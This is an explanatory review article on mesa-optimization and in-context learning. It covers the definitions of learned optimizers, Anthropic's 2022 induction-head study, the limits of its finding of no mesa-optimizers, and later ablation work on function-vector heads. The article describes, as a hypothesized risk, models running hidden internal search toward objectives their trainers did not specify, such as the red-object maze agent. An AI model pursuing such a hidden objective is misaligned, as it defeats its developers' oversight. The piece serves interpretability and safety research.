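# Do language models run learned optimizers in context? Evidence from induction heads and other interpretability studies

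## Mesa-optimization, in-context learning and the methods used to look for them

Mesa-optimization is a hypothesized situation in which a trained machine-learning model runs an optimization process of its own. To train a neural network, engineers choose a measure of error, called the loss, and a procedure, usually gradient descent, that adjusts the network's numerical weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Training is therefore a search for weights that give a low loss, and engineers do not write the network's inner workings by hand. This search ordinarily ends when training ends. The hypothesis is that training could sometimes produce a model that does some searching itself each time it runs, towards an objective that the engineers did not specify.

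Language models gave researchers a concrete place to look for mesa-optimization. These models predict the next piece of a text, and they get better at a task while processing a prompt that contains examples of it, even though their weights stay fixed. This improvement is called in-context learning. Whether the process inside the model that adapts to the prompt is an optimizer depends a good deal on what the word means, and researchers have used it in at least two senses.

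### The strict definition

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that lower the loss, and so is a planning program that searches through possible plans and keeps the best. If gradient descent (the base optimizer) produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" proposed as the Greek counterpart of "meta". Training selects the network by the base objective, the network selects its outputs by the mesa-objective, and the two objectives can differ.

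*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimizer. The cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. The person who designed the cap did the optimizing. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, and good results don't prove that it is one. A network that answers every question correctly might rely on many well-tuned rules and do no search.

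The distinction matters for safety because a network with an objective of its own can competently pursue the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave alike in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent that seeks red things would navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors.

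For someone with a network to examine, the definition comes apart into three conditions:

1. The network represents a space of candidates, including some that it does not end up choosing.
2. It represents an objective, some internal quantity that scores those candidates.
3. It uses the scores to select, so that a change in a candidate's score can change the choice.

A traditional chess program meets all of these conditions. It generates possible moves, evaluates the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best evaluation. A language model does not meet them merely by assigning a probability to every possible next word, because it could compute those probabilities without comparing any options against an objective.

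Even so, the conditions are less precise than they look. Hubinger and colleagues themselves wrote that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, and that this, along with the limited tools for looking inside networks, would make it hard to judge a given model. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, compares a loose and a tight reading of the term. On the loose reading, ordinary statistical regression searches according to an objective, and so does any component that scans many inputs and gives more weight to some of them. The essay rightly calls that reading unhelpful. On the tight reading, a chess grandmaster with one second to move is hardly an optimizer either, because the grandmaster has no time to search a tree of moves and must rely on habits shaped by years of slower search. The essay predicts that neural networks will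 resemble the hurried grandmaster, using heuristics that borrow pieces of optimization procedures, with no clean search routine anywhere. It concludes that mesa-optimization comes in degrees and that current models already do a little of it.

That may well be the right forecast about what networks contain, but it is too broad as a definition. Almost any capable network has heuristics that approximate the results of some search, so it is hard to say what observation would count against the hypothesis. The three conditions avoid this problem because a network can fail to meet them.

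### The broad sense

Many machine-learning papers use "mesa-optimizer" for something weaker, a learned learning algorithm. This is a procedure, acquired in training, that fits a model's predictions to the data in its prompt. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained networks to continue synthetic number sequences and argued that the networks fit a small internal model to each sequence as it unfolds. They call this mechanism a "mesa-optimizer", citing Hubinger and colleagues, to stress that it came from training rather than design. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) uses the term the same way in a mathematical analysis of a single-layer network.

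A learned learning algorithm doesn't have to perform a search. Suppose a baker has learned over the years to bake each morning the average number of loaves sold per day so far that month. After sales of 40, 44 and 48 loaves, the baker bakes 44. If the shop then sells 52, the new figure is 44 + (52 − 44)/4 = 46. This habit is a learned learning algorithm because the baker acquired it through experience and it fits a prediction to incoming data, but it involves no search, since the baker never compares alternatives such as 43 and 45 loaves by how much error each would produce.

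The case is awkward because the average is exactly the number that minimizes total squared error on the past days' sales, and the daily correction, a fraction of the latest error, has the same form as a gradient descent step on that squared error. An observer could describe the baker as minimizing squared error and predict every morning's baking perfectly. This description would be true of the outcome, much as it is true that bottle caps keep water in.

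The strict sense also does not imply the broad one. A network that compared chess moves by their consequences, but learned nothing from earlier positions in its input, would be a mesa-optimizer but not a learned learning algorithm. Researchers disagree about whether a network that runs gradient descent on its prompt also meets the strict definition. The sceptical essay *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* records the excitement about the idea of "an accidental mesa-optimizer in the wild". Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating evidence for the broad sense as evidence for the strict one without further argument.

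### In-context learning and its two measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from those before it. Given the prompt "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, milk:", a good model continues with "lait". Given only "milk:", it might continue with a price or a recipe. The two examples change how the model continues without changing its parameters. This is in-context learning, which *Context Collapse* (2026) defines as learning from examples in the input without updating the parameters.

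One measure of in-context learning is few-shot accuracy, the share of prompts in which the model correctly completes the last item after seeing a few worked examples. The 2020 GPT-3 paper made this measure familiar. It measures performance on specific tasks, but the result depends on which tasks the experimenter picks.

The other measure, which needs no tasks, comes from a study at the AI company Anthropic, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). It uses the fact that later tokens in a text are easier to predict than earlier ones, because the model has more context. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 0.10 at one position and 0.15 at a later one, its loss falls from about 2.3 to about 1.9. The in-context learning score is the difference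 between the average loss at the 50th token and the average loss at the 500th. The subtraction appears in both orders in the paper, so the sign varies, but only the size of the fall matters. The choice of positions was somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token the language and the type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token passages in the test.

The score combines every way in which context helps, from recalling a character's name to picking up the layout of a table, so it isolates none of them. It also leaves out the start of the text. Olsson and colleagues found roughly the same score in a tiny two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters, once both had passed an early stage of training. The large model still predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its lead within the first ten tokens, which the score does not cover. Two models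 with equal scores could therefore differ widely in few-shot accuracy, and a mechanism that explains the score may not explain few-shot accuracy.

Neither measure shows how the improvement happens. In the translation example, the model already knew the French for milk, and the prompt may only have indicated which of its abilities to use. Olsson and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a model is learning a new ability or "locating" an old one. Theorists have split along related lines. *Context Collapse* and *When Context Sticks* (2026) both describe two accounts. In the first, the network carries out something like gradient descent as it processes the prompt. In the second, which is Bayesian, the prompt shifts probability among hidden tasks of kinds that the model met in training, so that "translate into French" becomes more likely relative to "continue the shopping list". The model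 could also simply be copying patterns from earlier in the prompt, and different prompts may well trigger different mechanisms.

### Why hidden optimization might occur there

The safety worry about mesa-optimization concerns optimization that happens after training, when the model is in use and its weights are fixed. In-context learning is adaptation under those conditions, so Olsson and colleagues called it "an obvious future mechanism for such hidden optimization", whether or not it plays that role today. They reported no evidence of mesa-optimizers in the models they studied.

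Hubinger and colleagues thought that the existing systems closest to mesa-optimizers came from meta-learning, in which researchers train one network on many varied tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Researchers in two such studies claimed that their networks had learned to run their own learning procedures, without retraining between environments. A language model that picks up a task from its prompt resembles those networks, except that nobody deliberately trained it to adapt.

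Hubinger and colleagues also gave a general argument for why training might favour search, and it fits language models rather well even though they wrote mostly with reinforcement learning in mind (training by reward). Suppose an environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which calls for a different policy. Let *P* be the total optimization effort that training can spend, let *x* be the effort that the trained model spends on its own account in each situation, and let *f*(*x*) be what it costs training to build a model capable of that. Each situation then receives in total

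$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Training has to spread its effort over all situations, whereas a model that searches can direct its own effort at the current one. As an invented example, suppose the total training effort *P* is 1,000 units, and 200 of them are needed to build a model that adds *x* = 5 units of its own search in each situation. With 10 situations, pure tuning gives each one 100 units, and the searching model gives it 85 (80 from training and 5 from search). With 1,000 situations, tuning gives 1 unit and the searching model 5.8. The two are equal at 40 situations, and search does better above that. Prompts to a language model are about as varied as inputs get, so they fall in the range where search does better.

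Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. Probably the most damaging here is the assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy, since languages have a great deal of shared structure and one good heuristic may serve across millions of prompts. The same paper also gives reasons to expect heuristics rather than learned optimizers. Developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it once, which favours doing the work in advance and storing the result as heuristics. Any pressure towards fast answers favours this too. The argument is a reason to look for learned optimizers, but it gives little basis for estimating how likely one is to find them.

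### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the relevant experiments concern the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The running sum at each token position, called the residual stream, carries information from the first layer to the last.

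Layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three smaller vectors at every position, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted mixture of values to the stream. In a notation close to that of von Oswald and colleagues, the update to the vector *e* at position *t* is

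$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + \sum_{h} P_h \sum_{t' \le t} a^{h}_{t,t'}\, v^{h}_{t'},$$

where *a* is the weight that head *h* gives to position *t′*, *v* is the value there, and the matrix *P* writes the head's result back into the stream. The other components are multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, small networks that transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

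A forward pass is one run of the model from input to prediction. The largest model that Olsson and colleagues examined had 40 layers, each with 40 attention heads, and 5,120 numbers in the residual stream at every position. Any search within one of its forward passes had to finish in 40 layers. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* bases much of its scepticism about clean search routines on this limit, because search algorithms repeat the same step many times and a transformer would have to use separate layers for each repetition. A model can get round the limit by writing out intermediate steps, since each new token brings another forward pass, but then part of the work is visible in the text. Fully hidden optimization would have to happen in the model's internal vectors.

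### Probes, ablation, patching and reading the weights

A probe is a small model, often linear, that researchers train to read information from a network's internal activations. Von Oswald and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of the first attention layer of their networks and could recover the previous token almost perfectly from the vector at the current position. This showed that the layer had brought the two tokens together in one vector, but not that later layers use this information. Information is often present in activations only as a by-product. A powerful enough probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations, so researchers prefer simple probes. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may hold it in a form that the probe cannot read.

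Ablation tests whether a model uses a component by removing the component's output and observing what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, each time setting one head's contribution to the residual stream to zero and measuring the change in loss. If the in-context learning score collapses without a certain head, that head contributes to it causally, but the ablation doesn't show how. Removing a head that fetches data for a search could do the same damage as removing one that merely copies. Ablation can also understate a head's importance if another component takes over from it, or overstate it if the sudden zero disrupts later layers that never met such an input in training. The method also takes a lot of compute, and Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in their small models.

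In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. Suppose one prompt gives examples of translation into French and the other into Spanish, and both end with "milk:". If copying one attention head's output from the Spanish run into the French run changes the answer from "lait" to "leche", that output carries the choice of language, and the answer depends on it. Patching can therefore link specific information in an activation to a specific effect on the output, which neither probes nor ablation can do alone. It does not show how the model computed that information, and if several components carry the same information, patching one of them may change nothing.

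The most ambitious method is to reverse-engineer the algorithm from the weights, multiplying out the matrices to see which inputs a head matches and what it outputs. When this works, it comes closest to answering the question directly, because the strict definition concerns the algorithm the network runs, and the weights determine that algorithm for every input, not only for the prompts in an experiment. It has worked mainly in very small networks. Researchers at Anthropic had given a nearly complete account of transformers with one or two layers and no MLPs before their 2022 study, but in that study Olsson and colleagues wrote that they could not fully reverse-engineer the more complex heads in larger models.

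To demonstrate a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense in a large model, researchers would therefore have to combine methods. They might use probes to find representations of several candidates, such as words that could end a line of verse, and of a quantity that ranks them. They would then use patching to raise the rank of a rejected candidate and see whether the model switches to it. Without that intervention, they couldn't rule out that the network reached its decision in some other way and that the candidates and ranking were by-products with no effect on it.

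## The 2022 induction-head study and its report of no mesa-optimizers

Olsson and colleagues were looking for the mechanism that produces most of the in-context learning in transformers, not for a mesa-optimizer. They proposed a simple mechanism, the induction head, which is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If induction heads account for nearly all of a model's in-context learning, little is left for a hidden optimizer to explain. How much weight to give the paper's remark about mesa-optimizers therefore depends on how completely induction heads explain in-context learning, which differs a great deal between the smallest and largest models in the study.

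### The two-head circuit

An induction head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer. For example, the text "James Bond smiled. James" might be split into five tokens, counting the full stop. (Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study, used the same name to explain the circuit on the podcast AXRP in 2023.) The obvious next token is "Bond", and the circuit predicts it in two steps.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it. It copies the earlier token's identity into the residual stream, in a separate part of the vector from the current token's identity. The vector at "Bond" then encodes both the current token, "Bond", and the previous one, "James".

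In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 forms a query from the current token, "James". Its keys come from what the previous-token head added, so the query matches the key at any position right after "James".

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match with the query "James" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | James | nothing | no |
| 2 | Bond | preceded by "James" | yes |
| 3 | smiled | preceded by "Bond" | no |
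| 4 | . | preceded by "smiled" | no |
| 5 | James | preceded by "." | no |

The head therefore puts most of its attention on position 2. The value it copies from there encodes the token's identity, "Bond". Adding this value to the stream at position 5 makes "Bond" a more likely next token. Olsson and colleagues write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

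A single layer cannot do this, because a head scores an earlier position using only the vector at that position and the vector at the current one. Let *u* stand for the vector that represents a token when it enters the model, and let *W* be a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Leaving aside information about position, the score that a first-layer head at position *t* gives to an earlier position *t′* is

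$$s_{t,t'} = u_t^{\top} W u_{t'}.$$

For our text, this score depends on "James" and "Bond" and nothing else. It would be the same if the text had begun "Premium Bond". A one-layer model can learn from its training data that "Bond" often follows "James", and it can make tokens that have already appeared somewhat more likely to appear again. But it has no way to check what came before "Bond" in this particular text. In the second layer, the vector at *t′* also contains *M u*<sub>*t′*−1</sub>, where the matrix *M* describes what the previous-token head writes. The score then gains a term

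$$u_t^{\top} W M u_{t'-1},$$

which compares the current token with the token before position *t′*. If training shapes the product *WM* so that identical tokens score highly, the circuit is in place.

Transformers can also produce this behaviour through a different mechanism that uses token positions. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of it in GPT-2, an earlier language model from OpenAI. The earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes their positions to the induction head, which shifts those positions by one and attends to the tokens there.

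The researchers defined induction heads by behaviour, partly because they could not read the weights of large models well enough to identify the circuit there. They generated a sequence of 25 random tokens, repeated it four times, and measured how much of its attention each head gave to the token that should come next if the sequence repeated. The tokens were random so that a head could not pass by relying on which words usually go together. A separate test measured whether the head raised the probability of the tokens it attended to. A head that did both counted as an induction head. Under this definition, two heads can pass the same tests but work differently inside.

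### A sudden change early in training

The study covered 34 transformers, all trained to predict text. The small ones had between one and six layers, and half of those were "attention-only" models, built without MLPs to make them easier to analyse. Six "full-scale" models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The rest were small models either trained on a different dataset of internet books or built with a modified form of attention. The researchers saved copies of each model during training and ran them all on the same 10,000 passages of 512 tokens.

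In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose abruptly from below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms) to about 0.4, and stayed there for the rest of training. Since a difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, the model at first gave the correct token at most *e*<sup>0.15</sup> ≈ 1.16 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, taking a geometric average over passages. After the rise, the ratio was about *e*<sup>0.4</sup> ≈ 1.49.

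Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change and placed it between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, although their description of the small models gives 1 to 3 billion. For large models, this is perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. In the same window, induction heads appeared where there had been almost none, and the training loss, which otherwise fell smoothly, showed a visible bump. The exception was the one-layer model, which developed no induction heads, had no bump, and never gained much in-context learning.

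The changes in individual predictions also looked like copying. The researchers compared losses on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the phase change. The models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times in the paragraph. They became worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A rule that repeats what followed a word last time would make that prediction worse, but a general improvement in language modelling would not obviously do so. The researchers acknowledge that the paragraph is only one example, but they also tested small models more systematically. They recorded how the phase change altered the loss on 10,000 tokens, then found that removing individual induction heads shifted the losses in roughly the opposite direction.

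None of this establishes that induction heads cause most of the improvement, because something else might have developed at the same time and produced both the heads and the improvement. The researchers suggest, for example, that models may learn at this point how to combine the outputs of different layers. That ability would make induction heads possible, along with any other mechanism that needs several heads working together.

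The timing evidence is also much coarser for the large models. The researchers saved 200 copies of each small model at regular intervals, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model, doubling the number of training steps each time. According to their training details, one copy dates from about 2.15 billion tokens, so in the four smaller full-scale models the next two would fall at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion. Only one copy would then lie inside the window, and two changes a billion tokens apart could easily look simultaneous. Having many models only partly makes up for this, because the researchers trained each model once and gave all the models on a given dataset the same text in the same order.

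### Changing the architecture and removing heads

To go beyond correlation, the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head can blend the key at position *j* with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here α is a number the model learns for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The key at "Bond" can now contain part of the key for "James", so the model doesn't need a previous-token head, and a single layer should be enough.

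The results matched this prediction. A one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, while an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way did not. A two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than its ordinary counterpart. Olsson and colleagues had reasoned that if induction heads were only one of several major contributors to the improvement, part of it might come early and the rest at the usual time. On AXRP, Nanda gave this experiment particular weight because it is based on an understanding of the circuit and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of which heads to label as induction heads.

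Still, the smeared-key modification gives a head access to pairs of neighbouring tokens, which could help mechanisms other than induction. The researchers also trained smeared-key models with only one or two layers. They concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain in in-context learning and that larger models might well have additional mechanisms.

The strongest evidence comes from ablating heads in the small models and measuring the effect on the in-context learning score. The researchers ran more than 50,000 ablations, but most were repeats on the same heads at different saved stages of training. The twelve small models trained on the main dataset have only 504 heads in total.

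The study's main ablation procedure ran the model twice. The first run recorded every head's attention pattern. The second set one head's output to zero and forced all the other heads to keep their recorded patterns. This isolates the information that the ablated head passes on directly. It also hides most of the contribution of a previous-token head, which affects the circuit by influencing where the induction head attends. The method is therefore good at identifying the heads that deliver the final prediction but poor at identifying the earlier heads they depend on.

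In the small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Ablation is easy to interpret in these models because, once the attention patterns are fixed, the output is very nearly a sum of contributions from the heads plus a term that depends only on the current token. That term carries no information about the earlier context, so all of it must come from the heads.

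Removing most of the other heads made in-context learning appear to increase, which shows a weakness in the score. The researchers' explanation is that a model can often predict the same token either from general knowledge of language or by copying. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's average loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a score of 0.4. Damage to its general knowledge might raise these losses to 3.5 and 2.8, with a smaller rise at the later token because there is more text to copy from. The score would then rise to 0.7, even though the model had got worse at both positions.

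In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads again reduced the score, but their contribution is harder to measure because an MLP can combine the outputs of several heads, leaving no single head with a well-defined share. Some results were also unexplained. For example, ablating one induction head in the six-layer model with MLPs had the opposite of the expected effect.

The researchers did no ablations on the full-scale models. They estimated that the compute needed for a complete set grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, because a larger model has more heads and each run takes more compute. A complete set for a model a thousand times larger would take about ten thousand times as much compute. Stopping at small models is understandable, but it leaves the study without evidence from its best method on the models where hidden optimization would be most worrying.

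### Heads that match more than repeated text

Literal copying cannot explain how a model translates a sentence, so induction heads would have to do something more abstract to explain most in-context learning in large models. Olsson and colleagues looked for examples of this in their 40-layer model and described three heads, all of which passed the tests on random tokens.

One head mainly copied repeated text, and another helped with translation. The model was given an English sentence followed by its French and German translations. At each point in a translation, the second head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation was due next. Its attention moved through the earlier version slightly out of order because the languages order their words differently.

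The remaining head handled an artificial classification task. Each line of the text named two things, and a digit at the end gave the category: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, 3 for a colour and a fruit. To label "blue lizard", a model has to find earlier lines such as "purple snake: 2" and disregard "blue cherry: 3", although that line shares a word with the new one. On a range of similar problems, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the correct earlier positions. If it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels, about a quarter would have gone to the right category. (The study's table places this head in layer 8 and its text places it in layer 26.)

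These examples suggest a broader rule, in which the head finds something *similar* to the current token and predicts something similar to what followed. The circuit could do this with little change. If earlier layers give "temple" and its German equivalent similar vectors, a head that matches vectors will also match words with similar meanings. The researchers describe this as nearest-neighbour prediction, a classic machine learning method that finds the most similar past case and predicts the same outcome.

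The translation example is weaker evidence than it appears, because the translation head scored only 0.20 on the study's copying scale, which runs from −1 to 1, while the literal copying head scored 0.89. The translation head matched repeated sequences very well but did little on its own to promote the tokens it attended to. The researchers suspect that later layers process its output further. If so, the induction head retrieves the relevant word, and other, unexamined components do much of the translating. The researchers also chose all three heads as illustrations and did not ablate them, so it is unclear how much the model's performance on these tasks depends on them.

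### How complete the explanation is

The account of in-context learning is most complete for two-layer attention-only models. In earlier work, Anthropic researchers had traced the induction-head circuit in the weights of one such model. Induction heads are the only serious explanation of in-context learning in these models, because the only other candidates were simple copying heads, which also occur in one-layer models and produce little in-context learning there.

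Even so, the textbook circuit doesn't fully explain the induction heads in these models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a stricter test on two-layer models that his group had studied independently. The group replaced each head's attention with an idealized version and measured how much this reduced the increase in loss caused by ablating the head. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% of that increase. For the induction head, attention to exact matches of one token (and to the first token of the text when there was no match) recovered about 65%. Allowing matches on two consecutive tokens added another 10%.

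A fairly careful description of the induction head therefore left about a quarter of its effect unexplained, even in one of the simplest transformers that can have such a head. On AXRP, Nanda said he understood Redwood's work to show that real induction heads match on a looser window of recent tokens, although he had not checked the results himself. That makes sense, since a repeated five-word phrase helps a model predict the next token much more than a repeated "in" does. Nothing about the unexplained quarter suggests an optimizer, but it does show that researchers can correctly identify a component's main function without fully explaining the component.

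The researchers rated their evidence as weaker for larger models. They graded it on two claims: that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, and that they account for most of it. For small attention-only models, they rated the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLPs, they rated it as strong and causal for the first claim but only medium for the second. For large models, they rated it as medium for both, with correlational and mechanistic support for the first claim and only correlational support for the second. They rated the smeared-key experiment as weak evidence about large models, and the abstract heads as showing plausibility.

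Their final argument extrapolated from small models to large ones. Both go through similar phase changes, gain similar amounts of in-context learning and form induction heads at the same time, so the simplest explanation is that they use the same mechanism. If the mechanism changed with size, the researchers would have expected to see some sign of it in their measurements, and they saw none. Nanda later called this argument "kind of cheating" because it repeats the other five and adds the claim that they generalize, though he thought it was correct.

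The researchers consider the main alternative to be that other kinds of heads also form during the phase change. An induction head is one example of a "composition head", which uses the output of earlier heads to decide where to attend. Larger models have many more heads, so they have room for combinations that small models do not. If all composition heads appear together, then above some model size the others could contribute more than induction heads do, and the study's curves would look much the same. Later researchers identified another kind of head that matters for few-shot accuracy, the function-vector head, whose output carries a compact representation of the task.

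The study contains some signs that large models differ from small ones. In models with more than 16 layers, the researchers found a few heads that attend like induction heads but make the attended token *less* likely. They didn't know what these heads were for. The position of induction heads also changes with size. In small attention-only models, they form in the last layer, so they feed directly into the output. In the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most of them form before the halfway point. In the largest model, that leaves about 20 layers of attention heads and MLPs to process their output.

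### A score that hardly varies with size

The extrapolation depends heavily on the near-constant in-context learning score, which surprised the researchers. Large models are better than small ones at almost everything, so one would expect them to gain more from a long context too. The choice of the 50th and 500th tokens does not seem to explain the near-constant score. The results still varied only slightly between models when the researchers compared various earlier positions with the 8,192nd token, the last in a much longer context.

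The constant score could mean that the mechanism is constant too. If induction heads produce a gain of 0.4 nats in a small model, and a model a thousand times larger shows the same gain, there is no extra improvement to explain.

The score may equally be insensitive to what changes as models grow. The larger models start from a lower loss at the 50th token, and the researchers note that a further reduction of 0.4 nats is probably harder to achieve from there. A large model may need additional mechanisms just to keep the same score. The researchers could not explain why the extra ability and the extra difficulty would offset each other so closely, and Nanda was still puzzled by this on AXRP a year later.

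Nanda's figures also show how much the score leaves out. The 13-billion-parameter model outperformed the 13-million-parameter model by about 1 nat at the 10th token and by about 1.2 nats later in the text, where the larger model therefore gave the correct token more than three times as much probability. That 1.2-nat lead is three times the score, but nearly all of it cancels in the subtraction.

Averaging over ordinary text hides further differences. Olsson and colleagues note that the emergence of arithmetic would look "microscopic" on a loss curve, even though it is an important new ability. The same would be true of an optimizer that was active only occasionally. Suppose a large model ran an internal search on one token in 500, only at late positions, and this lowered the loss on those tokens by 2 nats. The average loss would fall by 0.004 nats, a hundredth of the score, which is too little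 to notice on a graph.

The score's insensitivity seems the better explanation, or at least a large part of it. A constant score is compatible with a single mechanism at every model size, but also with large models having much more than that mechanism. It therefore adds little support for extrapolating from small models to large ones.

### What the study reported about mesa-optimizers

The statement about mesa-optimizers comes in a short passage on safety implications near the end of the paper. The researchers mention the concern that in-context learning might work by mesa-optimization. They then say their work suggests that induction heads are the primary mechanism, "at least in small models". The passage ends with the sentence "We did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers."

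This statement is careful, and weaker than it might seem when quoted alone. The researchers do not claim that the models contain no mesa-optimizers, or that they looked for them and found none. The sentence just before it restricts the positive finding to small models, but the last sentence has no such restriction, so a reader could easily take it to cover the 13-billion-parameter model as firmly as the two-layer one.

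The researchers recorded the loss on individual tokens, with and without particular heads in the small models. They scored heads for copying, for matching repeated sequences and for attending to the previous token. In models with at least two layers, they also checked the weights for the connection between previous-token heads and induction heads. These are all suitable ways to find induction heads, but none of them tests for candidates, an objective or selection by score, which the strict definition requires. Most of these measurements could have come out the same even if one of the large models had contained an optimizer.

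An induction head is not a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense, because it does not generate possible next tokens and compare how well each would serve some objective. It does score many earlier positions and favour the highest-scoring ones, but the scores measure how well each position matches the current token, and so determine where the head reads from.

In the broad sense, the answer is less clear. Nearest-neighbour prediction is a very simple learning algorithm, and an induction head applies it to the data in the prompt. By that standard, the study did find a learned learning algorithm. Some later researchers have gone further and interpreted an induction head as performing a step of gradient descent. The null finding makes sense only if "mesa-optimizer" means more than a learned learning algorithm, as it does in the strict definition of Hubinger and colleagues, whose paper the passage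 cites.

The finding of no mesa-optimizers is well supported for two-layer attention-only models. Researchers know the main algorithm from the weights, ablations show that it accounts for nearly all of the in-context learning, and the models have few parts that could be doing anything else. But hardly anyone would have expected such models to contain an optimizer. As models get larger, it becomes more reasonable to expect one, and the evidence against it gets weaker. Small models with MLPs could have further mechanisms that ablating single heads would not reveal. For the full-scale models, the study shows that induction heads exist and appear at about the same time as most of the measured in-context learning.

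Even a proof that induction heads produce most in-context learning in a large model would not rule out mesa-optimizers. The remaining in-context learning could have a different cause, and an optimizer need not contribute to in-context learning at all. It could, for instance, plan the end of a sentence in a way that helps equally at the 50th token and the 500th. How much the null finding should lower anyone's estimate that an optimizer exists depends on how likely the study was to detect one if it was there. The researchers could not estimate that likelihood from their data. To do so, they would have needed a test whose result changes when an optimizer is present, which they could have checked on a network already known to contain one.

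## Induction heads and function-vector heads in larger language models

Olsson and colleagues never ablated heads in their large models, so they had only correlational evidence that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning in those models. Researchers have since removed heads from larger models, and the results support the claim only in part. Induction heads account for much of the in-context learning score (the fall in loss between the 50th token and the 500th). But few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate.

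*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. The largest is about half the size of the largest model in the 2022 study, but Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads in all 12.

### How to score a head

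A function vector is a vector that represents a task. Suppose a prompt lists ten words with their opposites and then gives a new word. Certain heads write a vector into the residual stream that roughly means "give the opposite". If an experimenter adds this vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no useful examples, the model often still gives the opposite. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. discovered such vectors at about the same time.

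Yin and Steinhardt scored heads for induction much as the 2022 study did, by their attention on repeated sequences of random tokens. The function-vector score takes more steps. For each task *t*, the researchers ran the model on prompts with ten correct examples and recorded the head's average output, *ā<sup>t</sup>*. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. Finally they ran the model on a shuffled prompt *p̃*, replaced the head's output with *ā<sup>t</sup>*, and measured how far this restored the correct answer *y*:

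$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

Here *f*(·)[*y*] is the model's output for *y*. If that output is a probability, and the correct answer has probability 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. A head's final score is an average over many tasks, with 100 prompts for each.

Yin and Steinhardt classed the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads, or about 20 of each in a model with 1,024 heads. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Function-vector heads tended to lie slightly deeper in the network. The scores were still related. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing many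 of the highest-scoring induction heads will therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

### Removing one kind and keeping the other

To deal with this overlap, Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads "with exclusion". When they removed induction heads or function-vector heads, they skipped any head that ranked in the top 2% for the other type. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over the task prompts, which deletes what the head computed about the current prompt without giving later layers an abnormal input of all zeros. Setting the outputs to zero gave similar results.

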